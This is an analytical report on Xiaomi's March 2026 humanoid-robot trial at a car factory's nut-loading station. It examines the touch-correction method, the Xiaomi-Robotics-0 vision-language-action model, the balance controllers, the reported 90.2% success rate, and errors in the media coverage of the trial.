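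The revised method is less accurate than the earlier one but more general. It handles 15 objects instead of one, uses no real data and gets five corrections, where the earlier test allowed ten. A robot that loads the same nut all day has little need to handle other objects, so the earlier approach may better indicate what Xiaomi could achieve at such a station. A few real readings of one nut would be easy to collect, and in September 2025 such readings raised results from 40% to 100% in the hardest group of tests.

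In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues also tested six objects that were not in the training set, two from each category. They found that the skill only partly carried over, with lower accuracy where the contact patterns were hard to tell apart. Xiaomi, however, wrote in its post that the method showed "high robustness" on unfamiliar objects. The paper's description is more reliable because it comes from the people who ran the tests and is less flattering to their own work.

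### What this means for a nut on a pin

At the nut-loading station, the robot has to seat each nut on a magnetic locating pin on the fixture. The 10-millimetre tolerance in the revised tests is far too loose for that, and is twice the error Figure 02 was allowed when it set down sheet metal at Spartanburg. Even the average error of 5.2 millimetres would be too much. If a nut with a hole 10 millimetres wide sat 5.2 millimetres to one side, the centre of the pin would lie just outside the hole. The September 2025 results of 1.1 to 2.7 millimetres would be much more useful, particularly if the pin were tapered or its magnet pulled the nut into place.

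The test conditions were also easier than a factory's. The object stayed rigidly fixed during each attempt, whereas a loose nut can roll or tip when a finger brushes it. The hand's starting positions came from the same range as the training data, which varied only in the directions that touch can detect. The tests therefore did not include the errors that the method cannot correct. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept moving the object, and the hand followed it from one grasp to the next. This shows that the loop can recover from a disturbance, but not that it can do so with a part that nothing else is holding.

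The revised method also performs worse when an object feels much the same from different angles. A hexagonal nut, for example, produces the same pressure pattern every time it turns by 60 degrees. Its rotation around the hole doesn't matter here, because a nut fits on a round pin at any rotation, but the robot must work out from a few small patches of contact whether the nut is tilted or off-centre. Other researchers have met the same problem. *Physics-Informed Sliding-Window Particle Filtering* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes touch readings as sparse, intermittent and ambiguous for symmetrical objects. It uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the object's position and updates them with each new reading, so that the robot does not have to settle on one answer too early.

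By a rough calculation, the published method fell well short of what the station required. If a job involved two grasps, each with an independent 80.7% chance of success, both would succeed only 65% of the time. Xiaomi later reported a 90.2% success rate for installing nuts on both sides of the workpiece. The factory system must therefore have been considerably more accurate than the revised tests suggest, or have had help from cameras and the shape of the fixture. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues had named combining vision and touch as the next step. By March 2026, Xiaomi was using TacRefineNet at the station together with a vision-language-action model, according to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi's Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*.

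## The model that steers the robot, February 2026

TacRefineNet only corrects a grasp that other software has planned. In the factory, Xiaomi uses it alongside Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Lei Jun announced on 12 February 2026 that anyone could download the model, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. About three weeks later he said the humanoids' factory work was based on it, TechNode reported.

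Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of this size takes a noticeable fraction of a second to compute the robot's next movements, and it has to do something in the meantime. Much of the technical work behind the model deals with that delay.

### Two networks in one model

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in the current camera images, an instruction in words, and the positions of the robot's own joints. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. On the real robot, a chunk consisted of 30 movements and lasted one second.

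The first part of the model is a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It processes the images and the instruction. Xiaomi built it from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

The second and much smaller part, a diffusion transformer, generates the movements. It receives the intermediate results of the vision-language model's last 16 layers rather than a sentence such as "the brick is on the left", which would hold far less detail. The arrangement also saves time, because the large network runs only once per chunk while the small one runs several times.

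Many earlier VLA models rounded movements to a fixed set of values and had a language model generate these one after another, like words. This made the movements less precise. *π0* (2024), from the American company Physical Intelligence, instead combined a vision-language model with a separate network that produces continuous movement values. Xiaomi's model follows the same general design.

### Training data and stages

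The robot training data contain about 200 million timesteps, each a single moment in a recording of a robot at work. Some come from public collections. Xiaomi recorded the rest by teleoperation, with 338 hours of taking Lego structures apart and 400 hours of folding towels, and later tested the model on the same two tasks. At 30 timesteps a second, those 738 hours would come to about 80 million timesteps, or 40% of the robot data.

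Cai and colleagues added more than 80 million samples of images paired with text. These train the model to locate objects, answer questions, write captions and plan the steps of a task. Training then had three stages:

1. The vision-language model learned from both kinds of data, with six robot samples for every image-text sample. For each robot sample, it predicted several candidate chunks and a score for each, and training corrected only the candidate closest to the recorded movement.
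2. The researchers froze the vision-language model and trained the movement network from scratch on the robot data.
3. In post-training, they adapted the model to a particular robot, using only that robot's recordings.

The first stage uses several candidates because a task usually has more than one good solution. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained on all of them but limited to a single answer tends to settle on the average path, which runs straight into the obstacle.

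The image-text data prevent what researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains only on new ones. A version trained without these data scored zero on all ten tests of image understanding that Cai and colleagues used. The full version did much better but still trailed the original Qwen model on nine of the ten. Most of the gaps were modest, but on questions about charts it scored 59.2 against 76.8. Xiaomi (2026) somewhat overstates these results when it says on its project page that the model "matches" the original. But a robot in a die-casting workshop doesn't need to read charts, and on the one test about reasoning in physical settings, Xiaomi's model was slightly ahead, at 40.8 against 40.0.

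### From random noise to one second of movement

The movement network uses flow matching to gradually turn random numbers into a table of values that specifies 30 successive movements. Image generators use similar methods to make pictures out of noise.

To train the network, the computer takes a recorded chunk, a, and a set of random numbers of the same size, ε. It blends them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

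a(τ) = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and as τ approaches 1 it becomes the recorded chunk. The network receives the blend, τ, the joint positions and the information from the vision-language model, and predicts the direction from the noise to the recording, a − ε. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

When the robot is working there is no recording to aim for, so the computer starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in five equal steps:

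a(τ + 0.2) = a(τ) + 0.2 · v(a(τ), o, l, s, τ)

Here v is the direction the network predicts, o is the camera images, l is the instruction and s is the joint positions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the paper on the successor model, gives the same five-step rule.

For example, if the right value for one joint is 10 and the random starting value is 2, a perfect network would predict a direction of 8. Each of the five steps would add a fifth of that, giving 3.6, 5.2, 6.8, 8.4 and 10. A real network's first prediction is rough, because pure noise could still become many different movements. The network predicts the direction again at every step, when more of the chunk has taken shape, so it can correct earlier errors.

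The random start also means the network does not have to average the two routes around the obstacle, because some sets of noise lead to a chunk that passes on the left and others to one that passes on the right. But two predictions made a moment apart can go around different sides, which becomes a problem once the robot has started moving.

### What happens while the model computes

The model takes 80 milliseconds to make one prediction on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. The robot makes 30 movements a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, so it makes about 2.4 movements (0.080 × 30) during each prediction. Predicting one movement at a time would therefore be too slow to keep the robot moving at full speed, which is a practical reason to predict movements in chunks.

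The simplest way to handle the delay is for the robot to wait. It makes some of the movements in a chunk, takes new images, stands still for 80 milliseconds, and continues with the next chunk. Researchers call this synchronous execution. If the robot paused after every 15 movements, or half a second of motion, a job with 70 seconds of motion would include about 140 pauses. They would add 11 seconds, and the resulting 81 seconds would be too long for a line with a takt time of 76 seconds.

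According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), stopping and starting also changes how the robot and the objects it holds behave, so the model encounters situations that were not in its training data.

The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the robot keeps moving through the old chunk while the computer prepares the next one. Without further precautions, the arm can jump when it switches chunks, for example if the old chunk was taking it over an obstacle and the new one takes it under. Averaging the two paths would make the jump smaller but could send the arm into the obstacle.

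### How the robot keeps moving

Xiaomi's remedy is to tell the movement network what the robot will do during the delay. If the robot starts a new prediction after 15 movements, the process runs as follows:

1. The robot makes the first 15 movements of the current chunk.
2. The software takes new camera images and starts the next prediction, while the robot carries on with movements 16, 17 and 18.
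3. Those three movements are already committed, since the robot will make them whatever the new prediction turns out to be. The software therefore feeds them into the movement network, without noise, as the start of the new chunk. The network generates only the 27 movements that follow.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first three movements, which it has just made, and continues with the fourth.

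The committed movements must cover the whole delay, so 2.4 rounds up to three. During training, Cai and colleagues varied the number between zero and six. Six movements last 200 milliseconds, which leaves a good margin if a prediction takes longer than usual.

The idea comes from Physical Intelligence. The first version, by Black, Galliker and Levine, works with an existing model without retraining it. At each step from noise to movement, it nudges the new chunk towards the old one. They found that a robot made the same motions 20% faster this way than with pauses. But the extra computation lengthens the delay that the method is supposed to hide.

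In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), Black, Ren and colleagues moved this work into training by teaching the network to continue from movements it is given. This reduced the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds on a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, with similar success and speed. The drawback is that engineers have to decide in advance which delays to train for.

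Xiaomi built on this later version. An outside study, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), used simulations to compare four ways of handling the delay. It found this version the most robust of the methods that require training.

### Stopping the model from copying

Feeding in committed movements creates a new problem. A robot arm rarely changes direction within a thirtieth of a second, so each movement closely resembles the one before. During training, the network can therefore get a fairly low error by continuing the movements it was given and largely ignoring the images. Xiaomi calls this the "lazy effect". The resulting robot moves smoothly but reacts slowly when something goes wrong.

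Cai and colleagues' main countermeasure concerns attention, which lets a network of this type use other information when it computes each movement. An attention mask determines which information is available. With the usual mask, the network can compute each movement in the chunk using all the earlier ones, including the committed ones at the start.

Xiaomi replaced this with a mask shaped like the Greek letter Λ. Each movement can draw on the images, the instruction, the joint positions and the few movements just before it, but not on any other movements. The first new movements can still use the committed ones, so the transition is smooth. Later movements cannot use them directly and have to depend more on the images. Copying is harder but still possible, because some information can pass from neighbour to neighbour down the chunk through the network's 16 layers.

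As further precautions, the researchers numbered the committed movements differently from the new ones, so that the network could tell them apart, and gave more weight in training to samples with large errors. According to Xiaomi's project page, they also hid some of the committed movements at random, but always left the last few visible.

The images used to produce a chunk are still at least 80 milliseconds old by the time it is ready. *RAVEL* (2026) describes a later remedy, in which a small, fast image network supplies the movement network with current images while the large vision-language model is still working on older ones.

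### Lego bricks and towels

Cai and colleagues tested the model on a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. It had one camera on each wrist and another that viewed the whole scene. They compared four systems:

- Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with continuous movement and the measures against copying.
- The same model with continuous movement but without those measures, following Black, Ren and colleagues.
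- The same model with pauses.
- π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, also with pauses.

In the Lego task, the robot had to take structures apart and sort the bricks by colour into bins. It had three tries at each of nine structures: three with 5 bricks, three with 10 and three with 20. It also had three tries at a set of 34 bricks, some loose and some in groups of two or three. Each system handled 417 bricks over 30 trials. The success rate was the share of bricks sorted correctly, and the throughput was the number of correctly sorted bricks divided by the time taken.

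All four systems had similar success rates, but the two that paused did slightly better. Cai and colleagues explain that the continuously moving robot reacted more slowly and gripped less precisely. This put bricks under tension between the gripper's fingers, and some shot out of the work area. A correction that arrives 80 milliseconds late matters at this scale, because a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 16 millimetres in that time.

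The full version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 sorted the most bricks correctly per minute. It lost slightly more bricks than the versions that paused, but it worked fast enough to make up for them.

Whether this trade is worthwhile in a factory depends on how much time the robot has to spare. Once a station keeps within the takt time, working faster doesn't produce more cars, but each failure still requires a repair or somebody's attention. A robot that can finish in 60 seconds with pauses might as well pause. If it needs 81 seconds with pauses and 70 without, it has to keep moving and either accept some loss of precision or recover it another way, such as through touch.

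The Lego success rate counts single bricks, so it isn't comparable with Xiaomi's factory figure, which counts whole jobs.

In the towel task, the robot picked a towel out of a tray, flattened it, folded it in half twice and put it aside. Each system did two continuous half-hour runs with six different towels, and any attempt longer than two minutes counted as a failure. The full Xiaomi model folded 1.2 towels a minute, and the other three systems each folded about 1.0.

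The version that moved continuously but lacked the measures against copying was no faster than the two systems that paused. It often got stuck after picking up several layers of cloth at once. The robot would fling the towel to flatten it, fail, and then repeat the same motion instead of taking a new grip. The full version avoided these loops. This is good evidence that copying was a problem and that the countermeasures worked, but each system was tested for only an hour. Five attempts that ran to the two-minute limit would be enough to lower a robot's total by 12 towels.

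The comparison with π0.5 is less controlled. Cai and colleagues trained both models on the two tasks with the same settings, but the earlier training of Xiaomi's model had already included the Lego and towel recordings. Comparisons between versions of Xiaomi's own model are more informative, because those versions share the same earlier training and differ mainly in how they handle the delay.

### Scores in simulation

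In February 2026 Cai and colleagues also reported the best results to date on three widely used simulation benchmarks. On LIBERO, in which a simulated arm handles household objects, the model succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, compared with 98.2% for the best earlier model in their comparison. On CALVIN, which sets five tasks in a row, it completed an average of 4.75 or 4.80 of them, depending on the training data. On SimplerEnv, which tests models trained on real robots in simulated copies of their surroundings, it scored between 74.7% and 85.5%.

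LIBERO is now too easy to distinguish good models from each other. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models through it in September, and all of them scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, with Xiaomi's the highest. When the researchers changed the conditions but not the tasks, the average for Xiaomi's model fell to 73.9%, fifth of the six. They treat their figures for Xiaomi's model as provisional.

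| Condition | Success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 98.1% |
| Different lighting | 94.5% |
| Different object layout | 75.9% |
| Reworded instructions | 75.7% |
| Changes to the robot | 55.6% |
| Moved cameras | 40.2% |

A factory station avoids some of these changes, because the instruction is always the same and the feeder and fixture stay in place. The camera result is more worrying for a humanoid, because its cameras move whenever it shifts its weight or stands a little to one side. The model that Wang, Rao and colleagues tested had been adapted only to the simulator. Training on recordings from the humanoid should help, since they would include such shifts.

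### From two arms to a humanoid

The tests with real robots all used two arms mounted at a workbench. Cai and colleagues report no tests with nuts, on a humanoid or in a factory. Their robot did not have to balance, and its grippers are much simpler to control than Xiaomi's five-fingered hand. The model also had no touch input. The factory system therefore needed more, including touch, whole-body control and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Xiaomi Tech.

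In April 2026, Xiaomi showed the model putting wireless earbuds into their charging case, the closest published test to placing a nut on a pin. The gap between earbud and slot is less than a millimetre, and the case is so smooth that an earbud slides on contact. Xiaomi used 20 hours of recordings for this task, compared with 338 for Lego and 400 for towels. Needing fewer hours matters in a factory because every new station needs its own recordings.

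Xiaomi reported that the robot inserted three sets of earbuds in a row without failing. At two earbuds per set, that is six insertions, too few to establish a success rate. A robot that succeeded on only 80% of insertions would still complete six in a row about a quarter of the time.

Xiaomi has published six versions of the model, one with only the general training and five adapted to simulation benchmarks. In April it added the code for adapting the model to new tasks. The six do not include the version that loaded nuts in Beijing, so other researchers can repeat the simulation tests but not the factory result.

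## The March 2026 trial

For three hours, two of Xiaomi's humanoid robots set self-tapping nuts on a fixture in the die-casting workshop, and a machine then drove the nuts into a cast floor part. Xiaomi showed its model doing a similar job, inserting earbuds, in April. Almost everything known about the trial comes from three statements Xiaomi made between 2 and 4 March 2026.

### Three statements in three days

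Lei Jun wrote in an article on his WeChat account on 2 March that the robots had begun "internships" at the car factory. Zhang and Xing (2026) reported in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* that the robots had started working autonomously at two jobs, loading self-tapping nuts and handling boxes of material.

Lei also wrote that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures for one success, but a factory needs "10,000 consecutive successes" (translated by Ma, 2026, in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant*). At one job every 76 seconds, 10,000 jobs would take 211 hours, or about 26 eight-hour shifts. To have an even chance of completing such a run, a robot could fail no more than about once in 14,000 jobs, whereas the robots in the trial failed about once in ten.

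The second statement was a technical post that Xiaomi published the same day. It describes the station, the control system and the typical failures, and it is probably the original source of the 90.2% figure. Internet Info Agency credits the figure to Lei, but neither Zhang and Xing's account of the WeChat article nor Ma's contains performance figures. Several websites published English versions of the technical post, which differ in places, mostly because of translation.

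Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, made the third statement in an interview with CNBC on 4 March, at the Mobile World Congress trade show in Barcelona. Lu confirmed that there were two robots and that they could keep up with the line, but described the success rate less precisely than the post did.

### The nut-loading station

The station fastens nuts to a floor part that Xiaomi casts in one piece. This may be the rear floor, a large aluminium casting that replaces 72 welded parts. English versions of the post refer to the floor "after integrated casting", but the Chinese character 后 can mean either "after" or "rear".

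Xiaomi Tech and Robotics & Automation News (2026) describe the same sequence:

1. An automatic feeder supplies the self-tapping nuts, and the robot picks one up.
2. The robot places the nut on the fixture, where it has to fit properly onto a magnetic locating pin.
3. A slide table, a platform that moves along rails, helps bring the nuts and the floor part together.
4. The station tightens the nuts automatically.

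The robots therefore loaded the nuts and the station drove them, although Xiaomi's term "installation success rate" suggests that the robots did the whole job.

Dividing the work this way makes sense. A self-tapping nut cuts metal as it turns, which takes a strong, well-controlled twist, and a purpose-built machine can supply that more reliably than a robot hand. But the nut must be in the right place for the machine to work properly. Poor positioning can cause crossed threads, incomplete tightening or a damaged part, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*.

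Some English versions of the post mention only one robot, probably because Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural. Wilkins writes in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* that Xiaomi's video shows two robots, at opposite ends of the station. Each robot most likely loaded the nuts on its own side. If so, the success rate is for the pair, and an attempt failed if either robot made a mistake.

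The robots had two legs but did not have to walk. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, July 2026) described their work in March as standing at one post. In this respect the job was easier than Figure 02's at Spartanburg. Legs had no obvious advantage at the nut station. A robot with the same arms and hands on a fixed base could presumably have done the work without having to balance.

### Why the nut is hard to seat

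Xiaomi named three difficulties. The first is the shape of the nut, which has a ring of ridges, called splines, on the inside. The splines have to line up with the pin, so the robot must get the nut's rotation right as well as its position and tilt. A nut with 12 evenly spaced splines, for example, would fit at angles 30 degrees apart, so the robot would never have to turn it by more than 15 degrees.

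The fingers hold the outside of the nut, so they cannot sense the splines directly. A camera might see the splines before the nut reaches the pin, but the hand and the nut itself can easily block the view during the last few millimetres. The robot then has to work out from the resistance whether the nut is sliding on or has caught.

The second difficulty is that the robot grips the nut slightly differently each time. The nut may sit deeper between the fingers, lean to one side or be rotated, so the same wrist movement can put it in a different place. Xiaomi developed its touch method, TacRefineNet, to correct this kind of error.

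The third is the magnet in the locating pin, which presumably keeps a loaded nut in place until the station tightens it. But the magnet also pulls on the nut as the hand approaches, before the splines are aligned, and can drag it out of position or make it catch at an angle.

Xiaomi also published examples of failures. In some, the splines did not line up with the pin and the nut jammed partway down. In others, an awkward grip and the pull of the magnet caused the nut to fit poorly or miss the pin. Xiaomi Tech's summary does not include how often each kind of failure occurred, so it is unclear whether the main problem was the grip or the final alignment.

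ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* reproduces images of successful attempts, including direct placement, rotation, sideways movement and a second round of adjustment. The robot could evidently recover from at least some bad starts, which an arm replaying stored positions could not do, but each extra adjustment uses some of the 76 seconds.

### Learning from success and failure

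The factory system starts from Xiaomi's VLA model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which learned its movements largely by imitating recordings. For the factory, the company added reinforcement learning, in which the system also learns from the outcome of its movements.

Xiaomi's diagram of the training process shows two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the model's diffusion transformer, which generates movements, and the critic estimates how good those movements are. In a simple version, the reward would be 1 for a properly seated nut and 0 for anything else, so the critic's estimate would be the chance of success. If that estimate were 60% for one approach to the pin and 90% for another, training would make the actor choose the second more often.

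The training had two phases:

- In the offline phase, the system learns from existing recordings. This causes no wear on the robot and wastes no parts, but the recordings may contain few examples of the mistakes the robot will make.
- In the online phase, the robot practises and learns from its own attempts. It can meet a jammed nut, try several ways of freeing it and find out which ones work.

According to Xiaomi, reinforcement learning reduces the need for recordings made by teleoperation and helps the model adapt to new robots and surroundings. This is plausible, since practice can replace some demonstrations. But the English versions of the post don't include how many hours it saved or the success rate without it, so they don't show how much the method contributed to the 90.2%.

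People may also have helped during training. The post links to a project page named "hil-daft", and HIL is a common abbreviation for "human in the loop", meaning that a person guides or corrects a system as it learns. Such help would be consistent with Xiaomi's statement that the robots worked autonomously during the three-hour trial.

### Combining sight, touch and joint position

The robots had cameras in the head and at the wrist, pressure sensors in the fingertips, and sensors that measured the position of each joint. Xiaomi combined the data from all of them because each source can be misleading on its own. The fingertip sensors make up for some of what the cameras miss, but they also respond when a finger accidentally brushes the fixture.

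A sudden rise in pressure on one fingertip as the robot lowers a nut may mean that the nut has reached the pin or that the finger has hit something beside it. If the joint positions show that the hand is still two centimetres too high, the finger is more likely to have hit something, and a camera image may confirm this.

According to Xiaomi Tech, the combined readings also provided the rewards for online reinforcement learning. The robot can therefore practise without a person marking every attempt, provided the system detects success reliably. If it classified a jammed nut as seated, it would reward the movements that had caused the jam.

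### Keeping a two-legged robot upright

When a standing robot reaches forward, its weight shifts and it can tip over. Xiaomi uses two kinds of whole-body controller to prevent this. One calculates the best movement from a mathematical description of the robot, and the other was trained in simulation to keep the robot balanced.

The first controller ranks its goals in four levels: balance, safety, the task, and everything else. It deals with them through quadratic programming, a method for finding the values that make a sum of squared errors as small as possible without breaking set limits, such as how far a joint can bend. In a standard version of the method, x is the list of commands to the joints, and the goal at the first level has the form A₁x = b₁. The controller first finds the commands that minimise

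‖A₁x − b₁‖²

A humanoid has many joints, so there are usually many equally good solutions. They can be written as

x = x₁ + N₁z, where A₁N₁ = 0

Here x₁ is one good solution, and N₁z stands for all the changes that don't affect the first goal, a set called the null space. Similarly, a person can rest a hand on a table and move the elbow without moving the hand. The controller looks only within the null space for the best solution to the second goal, then does the same for the third and fourth goals with whatever freedom remains.

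A small example shows how strict priorities differ from a compromise. Suppose a robot has two joints with commands x and y. Balance requires x + y = 10, the task requires x = 8, and a less important goal requires y = 5. With strict priorities, the controller chooses x = 8 and y = 2, which meets the first two goals exactly and misses the third by 3. If it weighted all three goals equally, the smallest total squared error would be at x = 7 and y = 4. These add up to 11, so the robot would lose some balance to get closer to a minor goal.

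At the nut station, this ranking means the controller should let the hand stop short of the pin if reaching it would tip the robot over. The attempt might fail, but the robot would stay upright. Xiaomi reported that the controller finds each solution in less than a millisecond. If the VLA model produced 30 movements a second, as in its laboratory tests, the controller could recalculate the robot's posture more than 30 times between movements.

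The mathematical controller depends on an accurate description of the robot and its contact with the floor, which can be hard to provide when something unexpected happens. Xiaomi trained the second controller for such cases by simulating many robots at once and exposing them to random disturbances. The company then used it on the real robot without further training.

Robotics & Automation News reports millions of disturbances, Humanoid Guide hundreds of millions and Xiaomi Tech's summary billions. The differences probably come from translation into English, since Chinese has a separate word for 100 million, 亿, which is often mistranslated. Any of these figures would be weak evidence of how well the controller works on a factory floor.

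### What Xiaomi reported

The result has three parts:

- The robots worked autonomously for three hours without a break.
- They achieved a two-sided success rate of 90.2%.
- They met the line's fastest cycle time, 76 seconds.

An attempt counted as a success only if the nuts on both sides were in place, so each side's success rate must have been at least 90.2%, and was very probably higher.

Lu's version was easier to misunderstand. In the technical post, the percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded. Stock Alarm's *Xiaomi trials humanoid robots in its EV factory* reproduces CNBC's summary that the two robots "can complete 90% of the work in three hours". This could mean that they did 90% as much work as people would have done, or that they ran out of time with a tenth of the work left, neither of which follows from the post.

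The looser version also makes it unclear which work the figure covers. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Trials Humanoid Robots at China EV Factory Assembly Line* gives the figure as 90% of "assigned work" and mentions both installing nuts and moving materials. In the post, the 90.2% applies only to installing nuts. In March, Xiaomi published no success rate for moving boxes.

TechRepublic asked whether the 90% included partly completed jobs. It probably excluded those in which only one side was right, since the post referred to two-sided success. It is less clear how Xiaomi classified a nut that went on properly but took too long.

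### "Interns" and the other stations

Lu told CNBC that the robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". Lei had made the same comparison two days earlier and also called the robots somewhat clumsy. Both described the robots modestly, although Xiaomi had good reason to promote the trial.

TechRepublic extended the comparison, adding that interns have supervisors and that someone corrects their mistakes before they cause trouble. This is a reasonable guess about how a factory would run such a trial, but it is the reporter's interpretation, since Lu's quoted remarks do not mention people correcting the robots.

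In the long term, Lu expected humanoids to replace people in some kinds of work and perhaps do things that people cannot, according to Humanoid Guide. But he said it was too early to know how large the market would be, and Xiaomi was not selling the robot.

The company was testing humanoids at two more stations, one for handling material boxes and one for fitting the badge to the front of the car. Fitting the badge is probably the more delicate job, because a customer will notice if it is crooked or the paint around it is scratched. According to the technical post, the robots' pace, pass rate, body coordination and hand efficiency still had to improve before Xiaomi could use humanoids more widely. Xiaomi evidently did not consider the problem of pace solved, even though the robots had met the 76-second requirement.

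### Errors in the coverage

Wilkins wrote that the robots were putting "lugnuts" on a vehicle chassis, and Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’* also called the nuts lug nuts. This is the most obvious error, because lug nuts hold a car's wheels on, and the robots were working in the die-casting workshop, long before a car has wheels. The nuts they handled go into the floor.

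The robots moved nuts from a feeder to a fixture and the station tightened them, but another common version is that the robots fitted screws and nuts to the chassis. The word "fitted" is the most serious problem, because it credits the robots with the tightening. Xiaomi's account also does not mention screws, and "chassis" is at best a loose term for a cast floor, which is part of the body. Carmakers generally use "chassis" for the suspension, steering and brakes. Weber, for example, placed the robots on a "chassis production line", though the same article correctly describes how they moved the nuts.

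Weber and Outlook Business also identified the robots as CyberOne, which Xiaomi presented in 2022. This is probably wrong, at least if they meant the original machine. CyberOne had 21 degrees of freedom in its whole body. If the factory robots used the hand from Xiaomi's touch research, which has 11, they had 22 in their two hands alone.

One of the other stations under test handled totes, the plastic boxes factories use to move parts. Robotics & Automation News called it a "toilet bin handling workstation", almost certainly because of a mistranslation.

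RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* (2026) said in its headline that the robot was still slower than the factory, because it needed 76 seconds for one task while the factory built a whole car in that time. This confuses the line's takt time, the interval between finished cars, with the time it takes to build one. A robot that does its station's task in 76 seconds is just fast enough to keep up with the line.

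Wilkins argued that two people would undoubtedly be faster. That may be true, but the article contains no measured time for a worker at this station, and a faster worker would not increase the line's output.

### What Xiaomi left out

On 3 March eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* (2026) listed the information missing from Lei's announcement, including the number of completed cycles, how often operators stepped in, and any independent confirmation. The technical post supplied a success rate and examples of failures, but left most of the other questions open. Four omissions matter most:

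- **The number of attempts.** Three hours at one attempt every 76 seconds would allow about 142. The real number could be lower if the station had to wait for parts.
- **Interventions.** A jammed nut has to come off the pin before the next one can go on. Xiaomi did not disclose whether the robots removed such nuts themselves or a worker did it for them. "Autonomous" may mean only that nobody was steering the robots.
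- **Downtime.** The robots may have worked continuously while the station around them stopped now and then, for example to clear a fault. It is also unclear whether Xiaomi's clock kept running during any such stops.
- **What happened to the parts.** Lu spoke of robots "in our production lines", which suggests real production, but also said that they were not doing an official job. The floor parts could have gone into cars for sale, perhaps after a worker had checked every nut, or Xiaomi could have used them only for the test.

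If Xiaomi recorded many shifts and published the best three hours, the robots' usual success rate was lower than 90.2%. The figure is a fair measure of what they could do at the time if the company fixed the start and end of the test in advance.

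## Did the robots keep pace with the line?

Lu Weibing told CNBC that the two robots could keep up with a factory that turns out a car every 76 seconds. By Xiaomi's figures, the robots attempted parts at that pace, but about one attempt in ten failed. Unless a person corrected the failures, the station fell behind the line, producing a good floor part every 84 seconds on average (76 ÷ 0.902).

This calculation and those that follow assume one attempt every 76 seconds.

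### Fast enough for the line

Xiaomi says the robots kept within the takt time, which is all a station has to do to keep pace with the line. ChinaEVHome describes that time, 76 seconds, as the line's fastest requirement, so the robots have time to spare when the line runs more slowly.

It is less clear whether 76 seconds was a limit for each attempt or the robots' average time. Their times must have varied, because some nuts went straight onto the pin while others needed turning or a second adjustment. If 76 seconds was the average, perhaps half of the attempts ran late. Xiaomi probably meant a limit, because a station that was late for every other car would hold up the line all day. Xiaomi could settle this by publishing the share of attempts that finished within 76 seconds.

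The robots may have taken less than 76 seconds, because the slide table and the tightening machine also need time. If these took 15 seconds and the robots could not load the next nuts in the meantime, the robots had to finish in 61 seconds.

### As fast as a person?

TechRepublic inferred from the 76-second pace that the robots had to move at human speed or faster. That doesn't follow, since a worker at the station might finish in half that time. Wilkins was sure that two people would beat the robots.

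A faster worker would have time left over for other work. If a person needed 30 seconds to load the nuts on one side, they would have 46 seconds left in each 76-second cycle. That is enough to load the other side as well, so one person could do the work of two robots. Robots that need the full 76 seconds have no time for extra work or for a second try when a nut jams.

In the quoted remarks and the technical post, Lu and Xiaomi compared the robots with the line, not with a worker. The closest comparisons with workers come from other factories. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, has a humanoid prototype that loads cloth into a sewing machine. Its chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a person's, according to 钱江晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026). The newspaper's reporter watched it take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. At a car-parts factory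 in Zhejiang, China, 15 humanoids made by Leju were 2.7 times slower than people, according to AutoPro's *Cái kết bất ngờ khi thử nghiệm 15 robot hình người* (2026). UBTECH estimated that its own robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a worker.

If Xiaomi's robots were in this range, a worker would need 15 to 38 seconds to do what took the robots 76. This is a rough estimate, because the jobs differ and the robots may have spent part of their 76 seconds waiting for the machine. Still, Wilkins is probably right that people would be faster.

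### What 90.2% means over three hours

Of the roughly 142 attempts that fit into three hours, about 128 succeeded and 14 failed, or one failure every 13 minutes.

The true total was probably not exactly 142, because no whole number of successes out of 142 rounds to 90.2%. It could have been 143, since 129 out of 143 rounds to 90.2% and a 143rd attempt could have started a few seconds before the three hours were up. But 120 out of 133 and 92 out of 102 also round to 90.2%, so we can't work out the number of attempts from the percentage alone.

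If the two sides failed independently, each would have succeeded about 95% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90), and a person would have had only one side to fix in nearly all of the failed jobs. If the failures had a shared cause, such as a change in the lighting, both sides would often have failed together, and each side's success rate would have been closer to 90.2%.

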